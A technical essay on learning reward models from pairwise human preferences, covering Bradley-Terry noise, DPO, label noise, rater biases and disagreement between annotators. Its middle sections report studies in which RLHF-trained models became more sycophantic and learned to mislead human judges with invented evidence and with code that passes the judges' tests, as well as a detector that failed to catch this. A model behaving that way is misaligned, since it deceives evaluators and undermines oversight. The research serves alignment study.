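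Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger reward model only on Reddit summaries, and it predicted 66.5% of the choices between news summaries. They describe this as nearly matching the agreement between annotators. From the agreement rate alone, we can't tell whether there was little left to learn or the reward model was 12 points below the best possible result.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether the gaps between scores are the right size. For the gaps to be right, a reward model must be calibrated, meaning that when it gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, people choose that answer 80% of the time. Researchers can check this with only one judgment per pair by grouping pairs with similar predictions. Multiplying every score by three would turn each 80% prediction into 98.5% without changing accuracy. Developers who report only accuracy would miss this change, which can strongly affect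 the policy.

### How the noise scale changes the policy

If developers trained the policy only to raise its score, it could drift toward strange answers unlike any that people had compared. They therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the language model as it was before this stage of training. If π(y) is the probability that the policy writes answer y and π_ref(y) is the same probability for the reference policy, they maximize the average of

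r(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

over the answers that the policy writes. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the quantity above gives

β · ln Z − β · (average of ln(π(y)/π*(y)))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The average in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π*, which is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*.

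This is where the noise scale matters. Choices reveal only the gap divided by the noise scale, so with enough data the fitted score r is the true score s divided by the noise scale, apart from a constant. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(s(y) / (noise scale × β))

Doubling the annotators' noise halves the fitted scores and has exactly the same effect as doubling β.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write two answers whose true scores differ by 1, and β is 0.5. With a noise scale of 1, the trained policy's odds of writing the better answer are e² to 1, or 88%. If the annotators are twice as noisy and the true scores stay the same, the odds fall to e to 1, or 73%, so the policy writes the worse answer more than twice as often.

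Developers who try several values of β and keep the one that works best will correct for the overall noise scale without measuring it. Christiano and colleagues instead removed its effect by rescaling the rewards to a constant standard deviation. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which fixes the additive constant but not the scale.

Neither a single β nor a single rescaling can correct for noise that differs between types of prompt. In *HREF*, agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% across 11 task types. If we treat these as agreement between two annotators and assume all pairs within a type are equally hard, the fitted gap is 0.9 for the lowest type and 1.7 for the highest. If the true gaps are the same size, training will change the policy more on tasks people find easy to compare. But the true gaps may also differ, and we can't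 tell from agreement rates whether the difference comes from the gaps or the noise.

With β equal to 1 and a reference policy that gives all answers equal probability, the policy would copy the annotators' inconsistency. If they chose a over b 73% of the time, the policy would be 2.7 times as likely to write a as b. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) argue that if people follow Luce's choice rule, training a reward model amounts to estimating a probability distribution over answers, which a policy could adopt. Developers who want the policy to favor the better answer more reliably than the annotators did need a smaller β.

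But making β too small also causes problems. When Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies increasingly strongly against an early reward model, people at first preferred the new summaries and then liked them less. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### Best-of-n selection and the order of the scores

Developers can also use a reward model without training a policy on it. In best-of-n selection, the reference policy generates n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten, or applying any other increasing function, doesn't change the selected answer.

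Best-of-n does not account for strength of preference, even when the reward model has measured it correctly. Suppose again that the reference policy is equally likely to write a and b, and that a has the higher score. Best-of-2 returns a with probability 75%, whether the gap is 0.01 or 5, because it returns b only if both attempts produce b. With a penalty and β = 0.5, the policy would write a with probability 50.5% for the small gap and almost always for the large one.

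In best-of-n sampling, the number of answers, n, plays the role of β. Researchers usually measure how far best-of-n moves from the reference policy by ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.0 for n = 8,192. This measure does not depend on the noise scale. Noise still matters indirectly, because noisier choices make it harder to learn the correct order from a limited number of comparisons.

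If only the order matters, developers may not need the Bradley-Terry loss either. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each comparison into two examples, the answer that won and the one that lost. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict from an answer's features whether the answer will win, and the log-odds of that prediction serve as its score. This is similar to ranking alternatives by their chance of beating a random opponent, as Heckel and colleagues do. Splitting the comparisons discards which opponent each answer faced.

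Researchers tested this idea in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, two sets of prompts, and different amounts and qualities of data. Existing reward models supplied the labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. For each new prompt, the trained reward model picked the best of 500 answers, and the researchers scored its choice with the reward model that had supplied the labels.

The classifiers generally picked better answers, and their results worsened less as labeling errors became more common, but the Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human data are probably noisier than that. If all pairs are equally hard, 67% agreement between annotators means each picks the lower-scoring answer 21% of the time.

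The errors in this experiment followed the logistic link exactly, so the Bradley-Terry model was correct, but the classifiers still did better. Their advantage must come from learning more efficiently with limited data, and it is not evidence about how people choose. The test also depended only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show that classifiers would be better for training with a penalty, where the size of the gaps between scores affects the policy.

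### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Solving it for the score gives

r(y) = β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this fact to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The choice model is still Bradley-Terry, but an answer's score is now β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy is to write it than the reference policy is:

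loss = −ln F(β · ln[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β · ln[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Suppose people choose a over b 75% of the time, so the gap between their scores should be ln 3. With β = 0.1, the policy must raise the odds of writing a rather than b by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, raising the probability of each word in a 200-word answer by about 6% would be enough.

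The method has a problem when everyone chooses a over b, because a larger gap between the two scores then always fits better, as with ten wins out of ten. The gap becomes infinite only if the policy never writes b. This is true for every β, so β no longer limits how far the policy moves from the reference.

When each pair has one judgment, every pair looks unanimous. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) criticizes direct methods for treating these labels as certain, even though people's judgments vary. Generalization offers some protection, because the policy can't fit similar pairs with opposite labels using infinite score gaps for all of them. But a large language model can memorize individual pairs, which removes this protection.

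A separate reward model can overfit in the same way, but if developers stop training it early, its scores remain finite and the penalty in the next step still limits the policy. Direct preference optimization has no such later step. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that the method's loss matches the penalized objective only at the optimum and doesn't hold the policy near the reference during training.

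Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues responded in 2023 with a broader family of methods, which Dumoulin and colleagues describe as maximizing some function of the choice probability. Direct preference optimization uses the log-odds, which increase as much between 99% and 99.9% as between 50% and 91%, so it greatly rewards a policy for making a nearly certain win slightly more certain. Azar and colleagues proposed using the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1, and called the method identity preference optimization.

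As Raheja and Pochhi write it, the loss for each comparison is

(score of chosen − score of rejected − 1)²

with the scores defined as before. If a wins a share p of the comparisons, the gap that minimizes the average loss is p·1 + (1 − p)·(−1), or 2p − 1.

| Share choosing a | Gap with the logistic loss | Gap with the squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
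| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |

For a single pair, the squared loss gives the gaps we would infer if the noise were uniform between −1 and 1. It therefore amounts to a different link function, chosen for its effect on training rather than because anyone thinks human errors are uniform. With β = 0.1, a unanimous choice changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The drawback is that the fitted gap is almost the same for an answer that wins 99% of the time as for one that always wins.

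### Wrong labels

Other changes to the loss deal with mistakes directly. In label smoothing, developers treat each choice as, say, 90% in favor of the chosen answer and 10% in favor of the other:

loss = −0.9 · ln F(gap) − 0.1 · ln F(−gap)

Smoothing reduces the best-fitting score gap for a unanimous pair from infinity to ln 9, or about 2.2. It also shrinks moderate gaps. If people choose one response 75% of the time, the fitted gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85, which affects the policy as a somewhat larger β would.

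Smoothing barely reduces the influence of a plainly wrong choice. Suppose the current scores favor one answer by a wide margin, but the annotator accidentally clicked the other. The next table shows how strongly this comparison pulls the scores in the wrong direction under three losses. The last column uses the 10% lapse rate from Christiano and colleagues.

| Current gap in favor of the rejected answer | Plain loss | 10% label smoothing | 10% lapse rate |
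|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.001 |

With a lapse rate, a choice's pull on the scores first grows as the choice contradicts them more strongly, then almost vanishes, because a random click becomes the most likely explanation. Statisticians call losses with this property redescending. They protect against accidental clicks, but they also give almost no weight to a correct choice that contradicts a badly mistaken score. This can make scores that are wrong early in training harder to correct.

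A large amount of data can also make up for many wrong labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) replaced human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which compared 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. In one condition, the model always chose the answer it scored higher. In the other, the researchers added logistic noise, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 choices.

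If the researchers had drawn a second set of noisy labels, the two sets would have agreed on 55% to 66% of the pairs, so the simulated annotators were somewhat less consistent than the human ones in most of the studies above.

Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and measured how much better the selected answers were than typical ones, as scored by the large model. Their theory predicts that the greatest possible improvement grows roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Growth is slow because the better the best answer so far is, the harder it is to find one that beats it. By this formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the greatest possible improvement by only 40%.

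The formula fitted well with and without label noise. For the smallest reward model and best-of-n selection, it explained 99% of the variation without noise and 95% with it. The results were similar for a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). With noisy labels, though, the smallest model's results fitted a curve in ln M slightly better than one in √(ln M), so this experiment doesn't establish the exact form of the curve.

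By a rough calculation, this many wrong labels need not do much harm. If a third of the labels are wrong at random, they cancel some of the correct ones, and it takes about nine times as many comparisons to get the same signal. So 300,000 such comparisons give about as much signal as 33,000 correctly labelled ones, which reduces the possible improvement by only about 9% under the square-root formula.

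This calculation depends on the errors being independent. The noise in the experiment was independent from pair to pair and reversed choices less often when the gap between the two scores was large. More comparisons would not cancel out a systematic error, such as a shared bias toward long answers.

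## What is learned when the noise assumption is wrong

A systematic error changes what the data measure. Suppose each answer has a bonus, c, for a quality that sways people even though they wouldn't value it on reflection, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the reader's opinion. The choice becomes

y = sign(s(a) − s(b) + [c(a) − c(b)] + ε)

Grouping the terms by answer gives

y = sign([s(a) + c(a)] − [s(b) + c(b)] + ε)

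This is the original model with s + c as the score. If the noise is logistic, a Bradley-Terry fit therefore recovers s + c and matches the choice probabilities perfectly. A bonus shared by every answer cancels, so only differences in c between answers distort the estimate of s.

Suppose people compare three answers about why the bread came out flat. One briefly gives the right cause, one lists nine causes including the right one, and one confidently gives a wrong cause.

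| Answer | s | c | s + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| List of nine causes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Without the bonuses, the short answer would beat the list 73% of the time. With them, it wins only 38% of the time. The list beats the wrong answer 82% of the time, and the short answer beats the wrong answer 73%. In log-odds, the last three win rates are −0.5, 1.5 and 1.0. The first two add up to the third, exactly as the model requires, so no test of fit would detect a problem.

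More data make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion. The true gap between the short answer and the list is +1, but after 100 comparisons the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.9 to −0.1, and after 10,000 it runs from −0.54 to −0.46.

A bonus for length is harder to isolate than one for the first position, because an answer has the same length in every comparison.

### Length, lists and agreement

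One way to measure c is to compare two versions of the same answer that differ only in the suspect feature. If the content is equally good, s cancels and the win rate depends only on c. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate their length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. Three people then judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

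Across the five features, people on average slightly disliked the exaggerated versions. The amount of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists, which people evidently like too.

A reward model can have a bias that its annotators lack. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models they studied. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, that answer won 65.5% of the time. Some of this advantage may come from better answers containing lists more often. A reward model that can't fully detect the better content may learn to reward the formatting.

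The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer answers that agree with them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a finding by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that answers matching a user's views are more likely to win in existing human preference data. In controlled pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more agreeable answer only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. The human results may differ partly because the rewritten answers in the controlled pairs contained open flattery, such as praise for an "insightful question", which people may see through more easily than quiet confirmation of their beliefs.

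### How training amplifies a bias

The harm from a biased score depends on which answers get the bonus. Suppose s and the bonus c are independent across answers and each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best of 16 answers by s would raise s by 1.77 on average. Choosing by s + c would raise it by 1.25, so selection still improves the answers, but by 29% less. Selection would make the answers worse on average only if c tended to be higher where s is lower, strongly enough to outweigh the selection for s.

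Agreement with a false belief meets the first of these conditions, because the agreeable answer is also the worse one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this case. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy with a reward model.) They start from the formula for the best policy under a penalty, in which the reference policy's probability of each answer is multiplied by exp(r/β). From this they prove that training changes the frequency of any trait by

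covariance of the trait with exp(r/β) / average of exp(r/β)

where both quantities are calculated over the reference policy's answers. A trait becomes more common if the answers that have it get larger multipliers on average.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction. The trained policy then agrees 54% of the time with β = 0.5 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes if the reference policy is confident enough to agree very rarely, but this depends on β. If the reference policy agrees 1% of the time, the trained policy would agree 2.7% of the time with β = 0.5 and 60% of the time with β = 0.1.

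When the penalty is strong, only the average rewards matter, so agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. When the penalty is weak, a few extreme scores can reverse the result. Suppose corrections all score 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3 because they are especially charming, giving agreeing answers an average of 0.15. Starting from 30% agreement, training with β = 1 reduces it to 24%, but training with β = 0.5 raises it to 55%. A developer who checked only the average rewards, or tested only β = 1, would not predict that increase.

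### Answers that persuade without being right

A model can also learn new ways to earn the bonus during training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with correct answers. In one, a language model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on their own test cases.

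For the reading task, the researchers trained two policies. One used a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model based on general comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs.

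Training raised the outputs' human approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely increased the share that were correct. The next table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +1.0 |
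| Reading, general comparisons | 46.7% | 70.2% | +1.0 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +0.8 |

These judgments were of single outputs, and we can treat each one as a noisy comparison with the judge's own standard. If s depends only on correctness, then s was the same before and after training, and the last column estimates how much c increased.

The judges put in at least as much effort when judging the trained models' work. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained reading models made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with more convincing invented or selectively quoted evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the students' tests. One such program passed only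 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the students could more easily see that it was wrong.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the trained models got more answers right and misled people far less often with their wrong answers. This suggests that the main cause was the flawed reward rather than the training method. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the effects may differ in size in newer models.

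### When no scores fit the choices

If the error adds a fixed bonus to each answer's score, the model still fits the choices perfectly, but some errors depend on which two answers are compared. If some pairs are noisier than others, or if people tend to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, there may be no scores that reproduce every choice probability. A Bradley-Terry fit still produces scores in these cases, and we can work out what they mean.

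Consider one pair in which a truly wins with probability p, while the fitted scores give it probability q. The average loss on this pair is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). We can rewrite this as

[−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] + [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first bracket doesn't depend on the scores, and the second is the KL divergence of the fitted choice probability from the true one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) use this decomposition in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* to prove that, with unlimited data, fitting finds the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average divergence, where each pair is weighted by how often people compared it.

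These weights can determine which answer ranks first. Suppose b is a list and d is the same list with one useful item missing, so people can easily tell which is better and choose b 80% of the time. A third answer, a, is short and harder to compare with either list. People choose it over b 55% of the time and over d 60% of the time.

If people compare all three pairs equally often, b's fitted score is 0.14 higher than a's, even though people usually choose a over b. This is because choices of b over d raise b's score so much. If the researcher instead has people with the same choice probabilities compare a with b ten times as often as the other pairs, a's fitted score is 0.15 higher than b's.

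The fit is exact if and only if the odds of a over b equal h(a)/h(b) for every pair that people compare, where h assigns a positive number to each answer to a given prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of strengths. Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition on how the data arise. The fit is exact if the winner and the loser in each comparison are independent draws, one from a distribution of winning answers and the other from a distribution of losing answers. The score is then

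ln(probability of the answer among winners / its probability among losers)

For example, if *a* makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers, and *b* makes up 3% of each, the odds of *a* over *b* are 3 to 1. Independence isn't necessary, but any choice probabilities that fit a Bradley-Terry model could have come from data of this kind.

Developers can deliberately create comparison data by taking every preferred answer from one source and every rejected answer from another. The Bradley-Terry model will then fit the data exactly, whatever the difference between the sources. If the source of preferred answers is wordier, wordier answers will score higher, even though no human annotator expressed a preference for wordiness.

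### How far small mistakes can spread

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives only slightly wrong scores. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, where a learner infers the reward someone is pursuing by watching them act.

The first result is that, when actions can vary continuously, the inferred reward can be wrong by a large part of the possible range even if the true person is as close as we like to the assumed model in every situation. The proof constructs a person who departs from the model only on the exact actions in the dataset. For example, someone with one particular goal might be much more likely than the model predicts to move a lever almost exactly to a certain position. This hardly changes their overall behavior, but a learner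 that sees only that movement may infer a completely different goal.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the habit has to match the data. A choice between two answers also cannot produce such a narrow spike. The closest equivalent is a pair in which one answer nearly always wins. Even rare random clicks then greatly reduce the inferred gap between their scores.

The second result rules out such cases by assuming strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downward by at least a fixed amount, k. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most 2/k times the divergence between the person's behavior and the model.

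For pairwise choices with logistic noise, the curvature is p(1 − p), so k is about 0.045 if gaps stay between −3 and 3. Suppose a bias leads people to choose one of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The divergence from the assumed 50% is 0.020, so the squared error can be at most 0.89. The inferred gap is 0.41, for a squared error of only 0.16. The bound is loose, but it guarantees that the error shrinks to zero as the model approaches the truth. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the largest error it allows requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

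Hong and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated people who planned only a short way ahead, misunderstood their surroundings or were still learning. They also recorded ten real people trying to land a spacecraft on a pad in a game. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed nearly perfect play inferred the wrong landing spot. Its error shrank steadily as the researchers added more of the players' real behavior to its model of how people play.

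### Regret or summed reward

The assumption about what the score represents can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues scored each short clip by summing its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people also consider where the clip leads.

A hypothetical delivery van starts five steps from its destination, loses $1 for each ordinary step and earns $50 when it arrives. In one clip it takes two steps toward the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −$2, so a model based on summed reward predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, but most of us would prefer the first.

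Knox and colleagues propose that people choose the clip with less regret, which measures how far the van's moves fall short of the best possible ones. If every move has a predictable result,

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from the end)

From five steps away, the best total is 46. After two steps forward it is 48, so the regret is 46 − (−2 + 48) = 0. After two steps back it is 44, so the regret is 46 − (−2 + 44) = 4.

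Both models were tested on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had first learned the rules of a similar but more complicated delivery game. After rescaling, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward, but much of the variation remained unexplained.

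Both models always led to nearly optimal driving when trained on about 180 choices or more, but with about 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the clips specifically to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without those clips, that model produced driving worse than random moves. The regret model also had an advantage, because participants had learned what each event was worth and could often recognize a bad move, which people judging an unfamiliar task may not be able to do.

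If people choose by regret and the learner assumes summed reward, the learner can still fit the choices perfectly. It gives each good step a reward of 0 and each step away from the destination a reward of −2, and these sum to minus the regret. In the original town, a van that maximizes these rewards still makes good moves. If a road closes, the true rewards make a detour worthwhile because the van earns $50 for arriving. Under the learned rewards, the van loses 2 for each step away that the detour requires and earns nothing for arriving.

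If people judge clips by summed reward, comparing clips of equal length also can't reveal a constant added to the reward of every step. This constant matters when a delivery ends on arrival. Knox and colleagues note that changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes it best never to arrive.

### Values or errors

In all these cases, we could say what the error was because we already knew what the person wanted. With only the choices, the fitted scores from the bread example have many readings:

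| Reading | s for short, list, wrong | c for short, list, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People make no systematic errors | 2.5, 3, 1.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| People overrate thoroughness and confidence | 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 1.5, 1 |
| People don't care which answer they get | 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 3, 1.5 |
| People want the worst answer and choose badly | −2.5, −3, −1.5 | 5, 6, 3 |

Every row has the same s + c, so every row predicts the same choices. We can pick any scores s and then choose c to keep the sum the same.

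Christiano explains that an AI system meant to do better than a person needs a model of that person's errors to know which parts of their behavior to keep and which to correct. Accurate prediction is enough to imitate the person, but it can't provide this information, because a perfect prediction includes all their mistakes. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) formalize the argument in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, the process that turns the reward into behavior, including any biases. Their first theorem is that for any behavior and any reward, some planner produces that behavior from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that always outputs the behavior, whatever the reward is.

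They also show how badly a system could do by acting on the wrong reward. If a reward R fits the behavior, so does −R with a suitable planner, and a policy that does well under one does badly under the other. So whatever policy the system adopts after watching the person, its result under some reward that fits the observations is at least half as bad as the worst result any policy could have.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual method of choosing between explanations that fit equally well, which is to prefer the simplest, doesn't work here because the simplest explanations tend to be absurd. The planner that ignores the reward needs no description of what the person values. A person who wants the opposite of what we think, and always does the opposite of what they want, is barely more complicated to describe than a sensible one. In the table, the most plausible reading needs two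 lists of numbers and the reading without errors needs only one, so choosing the simpler reading would mean treating a fondness for long answers as something people truly value.

The theorem allows errors that nobody believes in, such as always choosing the worst option on purpose. We rule these out without much thought, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we do so using assumptions that didn't come from the behavior, which they call normative assumptions. Ruling out absurd errors also doesn't settle ordinary cases. Some people want a thorough list, and their choices may look exactly like those of people who are merely impressed by one.

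### Evidence from outside the choices

Independent evidence of people's errors can narrow down the possible interpretations of their choices. For example, if people chose between answers that gave bread recipes, we could bake the loaves to see whether they chose the longer answer too often. Even rough knowledge of the errors is useful. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a biased person as merely noisy was sometimes worse than ignoring their behavior. Modeling the right type of bias worked better than assuming noise, even when the strength of the bias was only approximately right.

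Developers can also decide what counts as an error and correct for it in training. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the version with an exaggerated feature was labeled as worse. This reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, so most of the disagreement remained. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on the reward that prevents training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. To apply the penalty, someone has to decide which answers agree with the user and which beliefs are false.

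Another response is to give judges more time or help. Longer deliberation doesn't remove a constant bias, so extra time reduces c only if people use it to check something, such as a quotation or a calculation. In the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so careful readers can find them. But one of the two reward models for that task had learned from people who had no time limit, and the policy trained on it still became better at getting people to accept wrong answers.

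Other AI systems could help the judge by criticizing an answer, writing tests for a program or debating each other in front of the judge. Wen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They tested an automatic detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. It did little better than guessing on their own models, which had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

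Assuming simple noise can also be good enough when the task is narrow. Christiano thinks it works for driving from one place to another, where people do roughly what serves their goal and a simple account of their mistakes is about right. He doubts it works for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. Mistakes are easier still to identify when people choose between phone plans, because arithmetic gives the right answer. Nobody can calculate the right design for a city, so planners' mistakes can't be checked that way.

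## When one score stands for several people or several values

Comparisons can mislead even when nobody makes a systematic error, because the people making them may want different things. A Bradley-Terry model fit to pooled choices gives each answer a single score, as if one person had made every choice, and treats disagreement between people as noise in that one person's choices.

### From one judge to many

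Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that the ideal data for his law would be several hundred judgments of every pair by one observer. Case II instead uses one judgment per pair from each member of a group. He thought this substitution was probably safe for lifted weights but "not so certain" for handwriting or English compositions.

People who lift the same cylinder are all estimating one weight, so their errors tend to cancel in a large group, but when people disagree about handwriting, each may be right about what they like.

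If the gap between two answers' scores varies across people along a normal curve, Case II still gets the order right. Suppose the average gap is 1, each person's noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the gaps vary between people with a standard deviation of 2. The variances add, so the pooled choices look like those of one person with a noise scale of √5, or 2.24. The answer with the higher average wins 67% of the time, compared with 84% if everyone had the same gap, and an analyst who assumed a noise scale of 1 would infer a gap of 0.45.

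But one reader's mistakes and disagreement between readers call for different responses. If one reader picks the worse answer by mistake in a third of comparisons, those choices are errors to average out. If a third of readers really prefer that answer, giving everyone the other one leaves that third worse off. Collecting more comparisons would measure the size of this group more precisely, but it would not remove the disagreement.

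### A positive score with a negative mean

A group split into two camps, the case Thurstone warned about, can rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose a chatbot can suggest a bread recipe with or without walnuts. Relative to the plain recipe, 70% of people score the walnut recipe +1 because they like the taste a little more. The other 30% have to avoid nuts and score it −10.

With logistic noise, people in the majority choose walnuts 73% of the time, and people in the minority do so about once in 22,000 choices. The pooled share is

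0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005 = 0.512

So the walnut recipe wins 51.2% of comparisons, and its fitted score is ln(0.512/0.488), or about +0.05, but its mean score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3.

Changing the minority's score from −10 to −1,000 would hardly change the pooled share, because they already almost never choose walnuts. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) analyze a general version of this example in *The Sign Estimator*. If 70% of people have a score of +1 for an option, the fitted score is positive however much the other 30% dislike it, but the mean score is negative once the minority's score falls below −2.33.

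Asking everyone twice would expose the split, because people would repeat their first choice 72% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone had a score of +0.05.

Each person's scores are measured in units of that person's noise, so the mean is also open to question. Treating −2.3 as the right answer assumes that one unit means the same for everyone and that adding scores is a fair way to settle a disagreement.

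### The fitted ranking as a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes who made the choice, which instructions they were following and momentary noise in their judgment.

Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This slightly improves its answers for most users but seriously harms students who need the money.

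Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the alternatives by their Borda count, which is an alternative's average chance of beating the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. The result holds because a Bradley-Terry fit must reproduce each alternative's total wins.

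Suppose 60 people and 40 people score three answers as follows, and everyone always chooses the answer they score higher:

| Answer | Score from 60 people | Score from 40 people | Mean score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Answer a has the highest mean, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But b's fitted score is 0.3 higher than a's, because everyone chooses b over c. If we drop c from the study, a's fitted score is 0.4 higher than b's.

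The 60 people could also put a first by pretending to prefer c to b. Then a would still win 60% of its comparisons, while b would win only 40% and c 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

They also show that an alternative's Borda count is its average percentile among each person's scores. It therefore reflects how many other topics a student ranks below the grants, but not how badly the student needs the money. Extreme scores usually count for less than they would in a mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this could be bad, but could also be good because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

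The fitted order matches the order of the mean scores if people's deviations from the mean are independent and identically distributed across alternatives. But no method that uses only pooled comparisons can always recover the order of the means. In the walnut example, the same 51% could come from the split population or from one in which everyone slightly prefers walnuts.

### Estimating a distribution of scores

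As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(a chosen over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

This is the formula for Thurstone's Case III, with a neural network supplying the means and dispersions. Another version estimates a probability for each score on a fixed list.

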